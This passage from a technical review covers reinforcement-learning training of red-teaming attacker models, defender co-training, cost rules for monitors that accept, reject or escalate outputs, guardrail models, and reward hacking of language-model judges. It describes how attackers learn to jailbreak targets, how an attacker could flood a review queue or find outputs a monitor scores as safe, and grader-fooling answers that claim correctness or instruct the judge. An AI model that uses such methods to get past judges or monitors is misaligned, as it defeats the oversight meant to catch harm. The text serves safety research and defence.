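Using one similarity measure for both the reward and the evaluation makes the success rates hard to interpret, because similarity can reflect a shared subject as much as a harmful answer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR had an average similarity of 0.70 against Llama 2 70B, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 1% of its attempts successful. Against Mixtral, GPTFUZZER had a higher similarity than RLbreaker (0.79 compared with 0.75) but a much lower success rate.

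Requiring that a reply contain no refusal phrase removes some, but not all, false successes. Mohammedalamen and colleagues print one successful attack, on a request about teaching children to use firearms. The reply, with a similarity of 0.93, recommends checking local law, storing guns safely and finding a qualified instructor, which many people would call responsible advice. The reference answers can also contain refusals, and the researchers acknowledge that this may inflate the success rate.

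They decided against using a language model as the judge because other studies had found such judges unreliable under attack. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to similarity. Human ratings of a few hundred replies would show whether either measure tracks harm.

### When every attempt fails

Dense rewards are useful in GRPO because it learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and each group has eight attempts. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, so the attacker needs about 13 groups on average, or 104 attempts, to get one group with a success.

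The same problem returns when nearly every attempt succeeds:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with identical rewards | Groups of 32 with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 99% | 92% | 72% |

Larger groups are more likely to contain a success, but at a success rate of 1%, a group needs 230 attempts to have a 90% chance of containing one. Starting with a better attacker usually takes less compute. At a success rate of 10%, more than half of groups of eight contain a success to learn from.

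*No Offense Taken* (2023), a small study, shows that an attacker's initial success rate matters a lot even with PPO and a dense reward. It trained two attackers to draw offensive replies from a chatbot. One improved from 42.05% to 68.91%, the other only from 3.71% to 4.15%. The reward was −3 log(1 − r), where r is a classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. With natural logarithms, this is 2.1 at a probability of 50% and 13.8 at 99%, so the largest rewards go to replies that the classifier is nearly certain are offensive. A reply with a probability of 1% earns only 0.03, so a weak attacker gets little reward to learn from.

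In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) successfully used a sparse reward to train an attacker, DialTree, on whole conversations. DialTree writes up to five messages and reads the target's reply after each. Each conversation gets a reward of 1 if a safety classifier rates any reply harmful and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the attacker to imitate 397 example conversations to give it a starting point.

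During reinforcement learning, the program branches each conversation into four possible next messages at every turn and discards branches that are malformed or off topic. Branches from the same point share their history, so comparing them helps show which message changed the outcome. Guo and colleagues trained the program against a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, then tested it, without branching, against 12 other models, most of them much larger. The average attack success rate was 81.5%, compared with about 37% for the best earlier method. Each test attack used only five turns, so a large number of tries can't explain the result.

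The sparse reward unexpectedly damaged the format of the attacker's outputs. Early in training, about 60% of conversations had a negative advantage, and each update made all of their tokens less likely, including the markers that separate the attacker's reasoning from its message. The share of malformed outputs grew from almost zero to over 70%. Guo and colleagues solved this by leaving the markers out of the update whenever the advantage was negative, so the attacker could learn from a failed strategy without forgetting the format.

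### Three levels of reward

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) deals with the same problem differently, by giving malformed outputs a separate reward level. Its attacker, based on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, earns −0.2 for an output with no readable attack, 0 for a readable attack that fails and 1 for a success.

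The middle reward level gives GRPO differences in reward to learn from before the first success. In a group with six readable failures and two malformed outputs, the mean reward is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.087. Each readable failure gets an advantage of 0.58 and each malformed output gets −1.73, so the agent learns to write readable attacks. If one of the six readable attacks succeeds, its advantage is 2.57 and the advantage of each of the other five drops to −0.21, so the agent learns mainly from the success.

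When a group contains only failures, dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size, so a penalty of 0.02 would produce the same advantages as one of 0.2. The size matters only once a group contains all three outcomes. The lower reward levels also don't measure how close an attack came to succeeding, so a group of eight readable failures still provides no training signal.

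Padmakumar and colleagues wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in words. A larger model turned each goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a list of five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. They trained the attacker on 15 goals, mostly types of offensive content, and held back six others, mostly about code, such as making a model write malware or import software packages that don't exist.

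The success rate rose from 33.89% for the original Qwen3-8B to 85% on the trained goals, and from 20.87% to 29.35% on the unseen goals. The smaller gain doesn't measure generalization alone, because the judge also changed. A language model judged the trained goals with the same kind of question list that had supplied the reward, while fixed programs from garak, an open-source testing tool, judged the unseen ones. For some unseen goals, both attackers scored zero because the generated examples had drifted from what the program was built to detect.

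The training target also affected the results. The attacker that scored 85% was trained against Gemma 3 12B, and Padmakumar and colleagues selected it for its performance on trained goals. The best attacker trained against Qwen3-8B did better on unseen goals, where it scored 37.8%. Success on some unseen goals peaked before training ended, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting to its training goals. A developer who wants to find new kinds of failure should therefore keep some goals out of training and use them to choose between attackers.

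In earlier experiments, a single garak program supplied the reward for one goal at a time. For malware, the program only checked whether the reply contained code, and the attacker learned to ask for a vague "script for security purposes". Padmakumar and colleagues saw much less of this reward hacking when they used many goals and judging questions. Both the number of goals and the type of judge changed, so it isn't clear which change helped more.

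The researchers also tried a diversity reward, which was higher the more an attack differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. In one configuration, attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on unseen goals, but slightly less often on the goals used in training. With the settings that had worked best before, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. The researchers weighted both rewards equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights. An appendix lists the reward for success in these runs as 0.2 instead of 1. If that figure is right, diversity carried much more weight relative to success.

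The fixed collection also lets an attacker get the full diversity reward by writing the same unusual prompt every time, because that prompt stays far from the collection. Novelty measured against the attacker's own earlier prompts would fall with each repetition.

### Multiplying the parts of a score

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, gave their attacker a denser reward in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. GPT-4.1 rates each reply from 0 to 10 on three scales: how well it matches the intent of the request (a), how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward is

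A = a(c + d) / 200

The largest possible value is 10 × 20 / 200 = 1. If the reply is off topic, a is 0, so the product is 0 however harmful or detailed the reply may be. An average of the three ratings would give credit for the wrong answer, as these hypothetical ratings show:

| Reply | a | c | d | Average, scaled to 1 | a(c + d) / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
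| Harmful and detailed, but off topic | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.60 | 0 |
| On topic but vague | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| On topic and detailed, but harmless | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| On topic, harmful and detailed | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With the average, an attacker could earn 0.60 by steering the target towards an easier harmful subject. The product removes that incentive, but it adds the harm and detail ratings, so a detailed harmless reply can still earn 0.40 if the judge considers it on topic. Multiplying all three ratings would prevent this but make the reward sparser, since a zero on any rating would make the whole reward zero.

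A product of ratings has the same weakness when the target refuses, because all the ratings are then near zero and the reward barely differs between attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore also score the attacker's prompt for faithfulness to the goal, use of the assigned strategy and fluency. This second reward has half the weight of the first, and it varies between prompts even when every reply is a refusal.

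Adding the two scores directly can make one of them almost irrelevant. If the prompt scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the reply scores only 0.02, differences in the sum come almost entirely from the prompt scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalize each score within its group to a standard deviation of 1 before applying the weights. They set a score's advantage to zero when all its values in the group are identical.

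This mixture of rewards worked even for an attacker that almost never succeeded at first. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reasons before it answers, succeeded on 0% of requests from AdvBench and 0.5% from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. It often identified the task as an attack and refused. A third reward scored its reasoning for commitment to the task, and training raised its success rates to 79.1% on AdvBench and 71.0% on HarmBench. A reward for success alone would have given it very little to learn from, because at a success rate of 0.5%, about 96% of groups of eight would contain no success.

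Training also did more than remove the attacker's own refusals. An attacker trained from Qwen2.5-14B succeeded about 90% of the time against GPT-4.1 on both collections, in conversations of up to five turns. The untrained model succeeded about 60% of the time, and a version modified to stop refusing harmful requests did slightly worse, at 52.5% and 55.0%. A separate classifier judged the results, so the attacker hadn't trained directly on the final measure.

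More turns helped here too. The trained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 79.1% of AdvBench requests with one message and on 90.0% with several. The untrained model gained much more, rising from 23.3% to 59.1%. Extra turns therefore help an attacker even without reinforcement learning, partly because they give it more tries.

### Training the defender alongside the attacker

The same reward can train a defender if its sign is reversed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the attacker and defender in turn, updating each for ten steps while the other stayed fixed. The defender, a research model based on Qwen2.5-7B, received a reward of 1 − A on harmful requests. Half of its training requests were harmless, and it was rewarded on these for relevant, detailed help, so refusing everything would earn full reward on the harmful requests but none on the harmless ones.

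The defender faces a problem similar to sparse rewards. Nearly every defence succeeds against an untrained attacker, so the rewards hardly differ and the defender learns little. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a test set of disguised harmful requests, was 21.8% with this stage and 32.1% without it. The standard deviations over three seeds were 5.4 and 16.9 points respectively, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

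Training against a stronger attacker seemed to produce a safer defender, though Bullwinkel and colleagues ran each pairing only once. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 85.9% before training to 31.7% after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and to 21.2% with a 14-billion-parameter one. AdvGame, an earlier method that also trains both the attacker and the defender, reached 8.5%, but its defender answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test for excessive refusals. The defender trained against the larger attacker answered 93.6%, close to the original model's 95.6%. However, it answered fewer of WildJailbreak's own harmless requests than AdvGame's defender did, 88.8% compared with 94.4%.

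## When should a monitor accept, reject or escalate?

Some attacks still succeed after a model has been trained against an attacker, so developers often place a monitor between the model and its users. Whether the monitor should accept, reject or escalate an output depends on how likely the output is to be harmful and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cheapest of three actions

The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to classify a case. Researchers call declining the reject option. The name can mislead because the classifier passes the case to someone else, which for a monitor means escalating it.

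Let p be the probability that an output is harmful. Suppose that a missed harm costs 100, a wrongful rejection costs 10 and a review costs 2. If the reviewer is always right, the expected costs are

accept: 100p

reject: 10(1 − p)

escalate: 2

Review has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.02 and 0.80, so the monitor should escalate in that range, accept below it and reject above it. Without a reviewer, the monitor should accept when p is below 1/11 (about 0.09) and reject when it is higher.

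Real reviewers make mistakes. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the expected cost of those mistakes to the price of the review. If a reviewer is right with probability a, whatever the case, then

escalate: 2 + (1 − a) × [100p + 10(1 − p)]

With a = 0.9, this comes to 3 + 9p, and the band of cases worth reviewing shrinks to between 0.033 and 0.37:

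| Reviewer accuracy | Escalate when p is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.020 and 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.026 and 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.033 and 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.049 and 0.21 |
| 70% | 0.068 and 0.14 |
| 61% or less | never |

The upper limit moves much further than the lower one. Rejecting a probably harmful output outright risks a penalty of only 10, while a fallible reviewer might let it through, which carries a penalty of 100.

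A reviewer can be worth paying for even if she is right less often than the monitor. When the probability that an output is harmful is p = 0.05, accepting it is right 95% of the time and gives an average loss of 5. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time reduces the average loss to 3.45, because she catches nine in ten harmful outputs and most of her mistakes are rejections of harmless outputs, which do less damage than accepting harmful ones.

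Reviewer accuracy also differs from case to case. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describes satirical posts as a case where people are likely to do better than machines, because the meaning depends on context. Learning to defer accounts for such differences by training a program on past cases that include the machine's prediction, the human's verdict and the correct label. The training loss adds the machine's loss on the cases the program keeps to the human's loss on the cases it passes on, so the program can learn to send satire to people and leave simpler posts to the machine. An output with p = 0.05 should go to a reviewer who is right 90% of the time on that kind of case, but not to one who is right 70% of the time.

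The one-step rule is enough if every review costs the same, no verdict affects later cases and the monitor's probabilities are accurate. Reinforcement learning then adds little, because ordinary supervised training can supply p and an engineer can change the costs without retraining anything. Accurate probabilities are the hardest condition to meet because the lower threshold is so close to zero. Measuring a 2% harm rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 labelled outputs of the same kind.

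### A test on river temperatures

Yu and colleagues tested the cost rule on a classifier that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm migrating salmon. The classifier was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. The penalties were 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, the rule escalates a prediction of a safe day when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a prediction of a warm day when it exceeds 33%.

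Yu and colleagues built EcoTrust, a small model that estimates the chance of error by combining six kinds of evidence, such as the classifier's confidence and how unusual the day's measurements are. As they raised the penalty for a miss from 1 to 500, the share of days that EcoTrust escalated rose from 1.7% to 44.0%. They calculated the thresholds directly from the penalties, without any search.

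But Chow's rule, which looks only at the classifier's confidence, gave a lower total cost:

| Method | Days reviewed | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 |
| No review, alarm threshold adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| EcoTrust | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |

EcoTrust was slightly better at ranking days by their chance of error, but its cost was higher, mainly because it reviewed more days, which accounts for 0.130 of the 0.151 difference. The 1% threshold required it to identify very small risks after training on 1,195 days, only about a hundred of which were errors. Two versions of learning to defer had costs of 1.048 and 1.310, higher than reviewing every day, but Yu and colleagues adapted both to a fixed classifier and didn't test the full methods.

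EcoTrust beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other classifiers. A simpler model that only corrected the classifier's confidence also beat Chow's rule on six, and the two models' average costs were too close to say which was lower. Most of EcoTrust's benefit therefore seems to come from correcting the confidence. For a monitor, this suggests calibrating the existing score before building a more elaborate estimate of risk.

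Yu and colleagues simulated the human reviewers in this study. When the reviewers were right 90% of the time, escalation lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%. When they were right 95% of the time, it raised accuracy to 93.6%. Escalation improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the classifier would be on the escalated cases, which here was about 93% of the time.

The classifier did worse at ten unfamiliar river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. EcoTrust's safeguard, which treats unusual measurements as high risk, flagged every day at every one of these stations. Flagging everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if the reviewer made no mistakes and had time to check every case. A monitor with the same safeguard could overwhelm its reviewers as soon as users start making new kinds of requests.

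### When reviewers are scarce

Yu and colleagues prove that if the reviewer can take only k cases, the monitor should send the k cases where a review saves the most. The saving is the expected loss from the best automatic action minus the loss from the review. Suppose the reviewer is perfect, and the losses are 100 for accepting a bad output, 10 for rejecting a good one and 2 for a review. If p is the probability that the output is bad, a review saves 3 at p = 0.05, about 7 at p = 0.09, 3 at p = 0.50 and only 0.5 at p = 0.75. Escalating the most suspicious outputs first would therefore waste reviews on cases that the monitor could reject by itself.

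A shortage of reviewers has the same effect as a higher penalty for each review. If the penalty rises from 2 to 6, the escalation band narrows from 0.02–0.80 to 0.06–0.40. The right penalty is hard to set when outputs arrive one at a time, because the monitor must choose between using a free reviewer now and saving them for a later case, and the one-step rule doesn't cover that choice.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) describes how this happens on a social platform. The number of posts varies, as does the time reviewers have for them, and verdicts come back late when reviewers are busy. Posts that the algorithm doesn't send for review never get a verdict. Standard learning to defer leaves all this out, since it assumes a fixed penalty for each review and an immediate verdict.

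Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, solve a similar problem for a language model that answers questions. The state consists of the number of questions waiting for an expert and the model's confidence in its current answer. The system has two actions, to accept the answer or to defer the question to the experts, so it never rejects an answer outright. In each round it pays

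cost = h × (questions waiting) + d × (1 if deferred) + e × (1 if it accepted a wrong answer)

where h is the cost of keeping a question waiting for one round, d is the cost of a deferral and e is the cost of an error. The best policy defers when the expected cost of an error is higher than d plus the extra waiting that the deferral will cause.

In the main experiments, h is 0.03, d is 0.25 and e is 1, and the experts finish a waiting question in 35% of rounds. For the last question of a run, which can't delay any later ones, the expected waiting penalty is about 0.06 if the queue is empty, so the system should defer if the answer has more than a 31% chance of being wrong. If three other questions are ahead of it, the penalty rises to about 0.31, and the system should defer only if that chance is above 56%.

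The model's accuracy at each level of confidence is unknown at first, and the system can estimate it only by deferring answers for review, which lengthens the queue. KL-PBD, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues, uses a pessimistic estimate, the lowest accuracy that is still statistically plausible given the reviews so far. If 80% of the reviewed answers at one confidence level were right, the estimate in a run of 100,000 questions would be about 0.10 after ten reviews, 0.55 after a hundred and 0.73 after a thousand. The system therefore keeps deferring such answers, queue permitting, until there is good evidence that they are reliable.

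Saketos and colleagues compared methods by regret, the extra cost over a policy that knows the true accuracies from the start. They measured confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. The table shows three of their nine combinations of model and question set, each averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 questions:

| Method | Medical exam questions, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K mathematics, Qwen3-0.6B | NuminaMath, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
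|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 40 | 94 | 115 |
| KL-PBD | 100 | 288 | 299 |
| Takes the confidence score as the accuracy | 2,579 | 146 | 102 |
| Uses the average accuracy so far (greedy) | 2,237 | 1,468 | 1,141 |
| SALMUT-SF, reinforcement learning | 679 | 1,173 | 1,973 |
| KL-UCB-4P, ignores the queue | 7,611 | 4,655 | 23,363 |

Ignoring the queue was the worst mistake in all three. Trusting the confidence score worked when the score was accurate, but on the medical questions the score was nearly uninformative. Even when all 20 of the larger model's answers agreed, they were wrong about a fifth of the time.

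SALMUT-SF is an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy by trial and error using learned value estimates. Its regret was 3 to 19 times that of KL-PBD+ across the nine combinations. KL-PBD also learns by reinforcement in a broad sense, but it has to learn only the accuracies. It is given the costs and queue rules, and calculates the best policy from them. SALMUT-SF is only one method, which Saketos and colleagues adapted from another setting, so the result doesn't rule out a better learner. But it suggests that designers should give a monitor the costs and queue rules they already know rather than make it learn them.

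Safety monitors face harder conditions than those in these experiments, where the experts were always right, the questions came at random from a fixed set, and nobody was trying to get a wrong answer accepted. An attacker who knows that a long queue makes the system more lenient could fill the queue with borderline cases before attacking.

### Stopping partway through an output

A monitor can also read an output while the model is still writing it. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a related problem in which a small model can hand a task to a larger one at any step of its answer. After each step t, the small model has an estimate B of the probability that its finished answer will be right. Each further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, a wrong answer costs L and the larger model is right with probability q. If the only alternative is to finish the answer, the small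 model should hand over when

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

where T is the total number of steps. In Shaikh's simulation, q = 0.9, γ = 0.15, L = 1, κ = 0.002 and T = 40. The threshold after the first step is 0.828, while B starts at 0.60, so this rule hands over most tasks almost immediately.

The rule is too hasty because it ignores a further option, which is to take one more step and then decide again. The optimal-stopping rule includes this option. It works backwards from the last step, where the choice is between handing over and giving the answer. At every earlier step, the lowest achievable cost V is

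V(t, B) = min( γ + (1 − q)L, κ + average of V(t + 1, new B) )

and the small model hands over only if the first term is the smaller. One more step costs only 0.002 and may settle the matter, so the threshold stays between 0.02 and 0.08 for most of the answer and jumps to 0.75 at the end. In the simulation, this rule handed over 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right. The hasty rule handed over 68% and got 93.4% right. A single constant threshold, tuned by trial, got 95.8% right at the same cost as the optimal rule, so most of the benefit came from waiting at all.

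Shaikh also tested a constant threshold on 257 programming tasks with two real models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. To solve about 75% of the tasks, the models generated 30% fewer tokens than when the small model always finished before the system decided whether to hand the task to the larger one. The count weights tokens from both models equally, so the saving in compute is probably smaller. The optimal-stopping rule has not been tested on real models.

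Both versions depend on B being accurate. In the simulation, Shaikh made as many as 30% of failing tasks show the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model escalated 37% of cases instead of 47%. A monitor would have the same problem with harmful outputs that look safe. It also can't wait as long, since users may already have read the text by the time the monitor stops it.

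### What guardrails learn

Guardrails are safety classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. Most reinforcement learning in guardrails trains the judgement rather than the choice between accepting, rejecting and escalating. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail model at the bank Capital One with GRPO. AdaGuard receives a user's input with a list of written rules and decides whether the input complies with or violates each rule. It also predicts whether each decision will be easy or hard. In automatic mode, it writes out its reasoning only for decisions it predicts will be hard.

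The reward has three parts, each normalized separately. One rewards a well-formed answer, and another rewards reasoning when the predicted difficulty is high and skipping reasoning when it is low. Skipping reasoning on a case labeled hard in the training data brings a penalty of 1.5, while a correct skip brings a reward of 1.

The remaining part rewards correct verdicts. Whenever AdaGuard has reasoned about a rule, the training program also samples a verdict without reasoning and compares the two:

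| Verdict with reasoning | Verdict without reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1.5 |
| Right | Right, on a hard case | 1.0 |
| Right | Right, on an easy case | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.75 |
| Wrong | Right | −1.25 |

A language model then rates the reasoning from 1 to 5, and the program multiplies the reward by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Without further limits, AdaGuard could have exploited this factor by adding well-written but unnecessary reasoning on easy cases, which would have earned 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 instead of the 1.0 for a correct verdict without reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues therefore cap the factor at 1 when the reasoning was unnecessary, and they don't let good writing reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

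The comparison with a verdict without reasoning kept the model selective. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues removed it, AdaGuard soon reasoned about nearly every rule. With the full reward, it reasoned about 37% of them and was just as accurate. Accuracy here means F1, a score that falls with both missed violations and false alarms. The version with 4 billion parameters compares with larger models as follows:

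| Model | F1 over all tasks | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3 | 2.6 s |
| AdaGuard, automatic | 90.3 | 7.5 s |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 89.7 | 11.6 s |
| Gemma 4 26B, without special training | 90.3 | 3.9 s |
| SafeGuard 20B, low reasoning effort | 90.5 | 8.1 s |

Automatic mode was slightly better than always reasoning and took about two-thirds of the time. But turning reasoning off lost only one point and was much faster, and the larger Gemma model matched automatic mode in about half the time. AdaGuard's main advantage is that it needs less memory.

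AdaGuard doesn't use its predicted difficulty to send cases to a person. The prediction could be useful for that, since even after training the model had an F1 of only 63.5 on hard cases, compared with 90.0 on easy ones. It is unknown whether reviewers would do better on the same cases. The reward for verdicts also treats a missed violation and a false alarm as equally bad. The best verdict is then the more probable one, which puts the threshold for flagging a violation at a probability of 0.50. If the penalty were 100 for a missed violation and 10 for a false alarm, the threshold would be about 0.09. A developer who cares more about missed harm would have to change the reward or work from a calibrated probability instead of the verdict.

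*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a guardrail for agents that use software tools, can approve, veto or escalate a proposed change. Before an agent changes a booking or a customer record, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the change, using a list of reversible actions that people write by hand for each domain. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it can be reversed. A separate component uses the lowest score to choose among the three actions.

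Nothing in POLAR learns from rewards. The veto version blocks any change that scores below a fixed threshold of 0.80 or that it can't find a way to undo. The escalation version instead asks the user to confirm such changes, unless a recent message contains a word of consent. A "yes" to something else could therefore be treated as permission.

The only verified comparisons from Kang and colleagues are for the veto version. They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task reward improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting, mostly for weaker models on airline tasks. The strongest model's reward fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 in the shop. Task reward measures whether the agent did its job, so these figures don't show how much harm the vetoes prevented.

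Under the cost rule, reversibility affects the cost of a mistake but not its probability. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of being wrong. If the damage would cost 100, accepting the action costs 4 on average, so a review that costs 2 is worthwhile. If someone could undo the damage for 5, accepting the action costs only 0.2 on average, which is less than the review. A fixed threshold on reversibility alone ignores the probability of a mistake, so it blocks an irreversible action even when the user almost certainly wants it.

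Content moderation has similar gaps. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), from Meta AI, reports that reinforcement learning needed up to 100 times less data than supervised training to teach a language model to classify posts. *BLM-Guard* (2026) uses GRPO to train a moderator for video advertisements, with rewards for correct verdicts, following stated principles and using the right format. Both papers explain how to train the classifier but leave open who should handle uncertain cases.

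*Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) comes closer, because its agent chooses how to respond to abuse on a social network, for example by temporarily banning an account from sharing content. The reward is a weighted sum of the abuse that remains and the legitimate posts that the action blocks. The agent varies its choices using a method derived from Thompson sampling, so that it also learns about actions whose effects are still uncertain. However, the agent penalizes an account rather than judging a single output.

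Few systems, if any, appear to learn to accept, reject and escalate together by reinforcement learning, probably because developers can instead train a classifier and apply the cost rule to its probabilities. Shaikh recommends this separation because developers need to change only the thresholds when the costs change, and because people can inspect the probability. Learning all three actions directly becomes more attractive when reviews affect later cases in ways that are hard to model.

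### Harm that nobody discovers

Selective feedback distorts the costs from which a monitor learns. Suppose people discover only one missed harm in ten. Accepting an output then appears to cost

0.1 × 100p = 10p

instead of 100p. A review for 2 now seems worthwhile only when 10p exceeds 2, so the learned threshold for review moves from 0.02 to 0.20.

If 10,000 outputs each have a 10% chance of being harmful, accepting them all lets through about 1,000 harmful outputs, for a true penalty of about 100,000. Reviewing them all carries a penalty of only 20,000. But only about 100 of the harmful outputs are discovered, so the recorded penalty for accepting is about 10,000, and the monitor learns to accept instead of review. More training reinforces the wrong threshold. If no missed harm were ever discovered, accepting everything would receive the maximum reward.

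The same thing happens with rejections. If only one wrongful rejection in five leads to a complaint, the expected loss from rejecting appears to be 2(1 − p), which is less than the loss from a review for every output that might be harmful. Even if missed harm were counted in full, the monitor would stop escalating and reject everything with p above about 0.02.

Selective feedback can also mislead a monitor whose rewards are accurate. Suppose 5% of a certain kind of output is harmful, and the monitor starts by reviewing 20 examples. There is a 36% chance that none of them is harmful. If none is, a monitor that relies on the average from those 20 will accept all later examples and never get the feedback that would correct it. The greedy method tested by Saketos and colleagues failed in this way. On NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs with identical settings, and the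 runs with the fewest deferrals did worst. KL-PBD avoids this failure by reviewing examples when it lacks evidence about them.

Another remedy is to audit a random sample of accepted outputs. If reviewers check 2% of them, each harmful output they find represents about 50 harmful outputs that were accepted. Training then leaves out the accepted outputs that nobody audited and multiplies the penalty for the audited ones by 50. This restores the average penalty for accepting to 100p and the threshold to 0.02. The sample has to be random because outputs that users complain about aren't typical of the rest. Reviewers also need to audit rejected outputs.

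Small audits give noisy estimates of harm. If 3% of 10,000 accepted outputs are harmful, a 2% audit checks 200 and finds about six harmful ones, which scales up to the correct total of 300. But chance could easily move the estimate anywhere from about 60 to 540. With a harm rate of 0.1%, the audit would find nothing 82% of the time. Reviewers can reduce the noise by checking a larger share of outputs near the threshold, for example 10% of those with p between 0.01 and 0.02 and 1% of those below. Each harmful output found then counts as 10 in the first group and 100 in the second.

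Auditors' errors matter most when harm is rare. If 1% of accepted outputs are harmful and an auditor is right 90% of the time, she will label 10.8% as harmful, and about 92% of those labels will be false alarms. If developers know her error rate, they can estimate the true rate of harm as (0.108 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.01. To measure her error rate, they can mix in cases with known answers or have a second person check the outputs she flags and a sample of those she clears.

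Audits also have to continue after the monitor has settled on its thresholds. KL-PBD largely stops reviewing answers at a given confidence level once it has enough evidence that they are reliable, which makes sense if their accuracy never changes. But attackers can lower that accuracy by finding a kind of harmful output that the monitor scores as safe. A random audit can still catch such outputs, because their chance of selection doesn't depend on the monitor's score.

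## How are the rewards gamed, and what reduces it?

A judge that makes few mistakes can still give most of its rewards to failures if successes are rare. Suppose an attacker truly succeeds in 1% of its attempts, and the judge recognizes 95% of successes but wrongly accepts 2% of failures. In 10,000 attempts, the judge rewards 95 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so about 68% of the rewarded attempts are false. That share would fall to 16% if the true success rate were 10%, and to 2% if it were 50%. The problem is therefore worst early in training and against well-defended target models.

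Whether training reinforces these false successes depends on how the judge's errors are spread. If the judge accepted failures at random, every kind of failure would have a 2% chance of a reward and every real success a 95% chance, so over many samples the policy would still move towards real success. But judges tend to repeat a mistake on similar answers. Suppose all 198 false rewards go to one kind of empty reply, which makes up 330 of the attempts and which the judge accepts 60% of the time. This reply earns about twice as many rewards as the real successes, so a policy-gradient update reinforces it about twice as strongly. It is also easier to repeat, because the judge may accept the same empty reply on every request, while a real success may need a new approach each time.

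Any search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates favors those whose scores are mistakenly high, just as hyperparameter tuning favors settings that benefit from validation noise. Reinforcement learning also makes the next batch of attempts resemble the ones that benefited from scoring errors in the last batch.

### Predicting the first loophole

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can predict before training which of a judge's errors a policy will exploit. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. The only reward came from the judge, a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. A rule-based checker, which did not affect the reward, recorded whether each answer was right.

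They defined 14 families of wrong answers, all taken from earlier work on fooling such judges. One family contains only punctuation. Others repeat a verdict, claim that the answer is correct, give the grader instructions, or announce some reasoning and then stop. A program assigned a response to a family only if the pattern dominated the response and the response contained no real mathematical work or final answer in the required format.

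Lyu and colleagues then calculated each family's exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

N is the number of responses per training step, here 256, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that belong to the family, and f is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the family's typical answer. Exposure is the expected number of false rewards per step. A family with p = 4% and f = 60% has an exposure of 6.1, while one with p = 0.3% and f = 90% has an exposure of 0.7. Someone who tested only the judge would worry more about the second family.

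Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the families, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with wrong ones. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting policies. In total, planted answers made up about a quarter of the examples.

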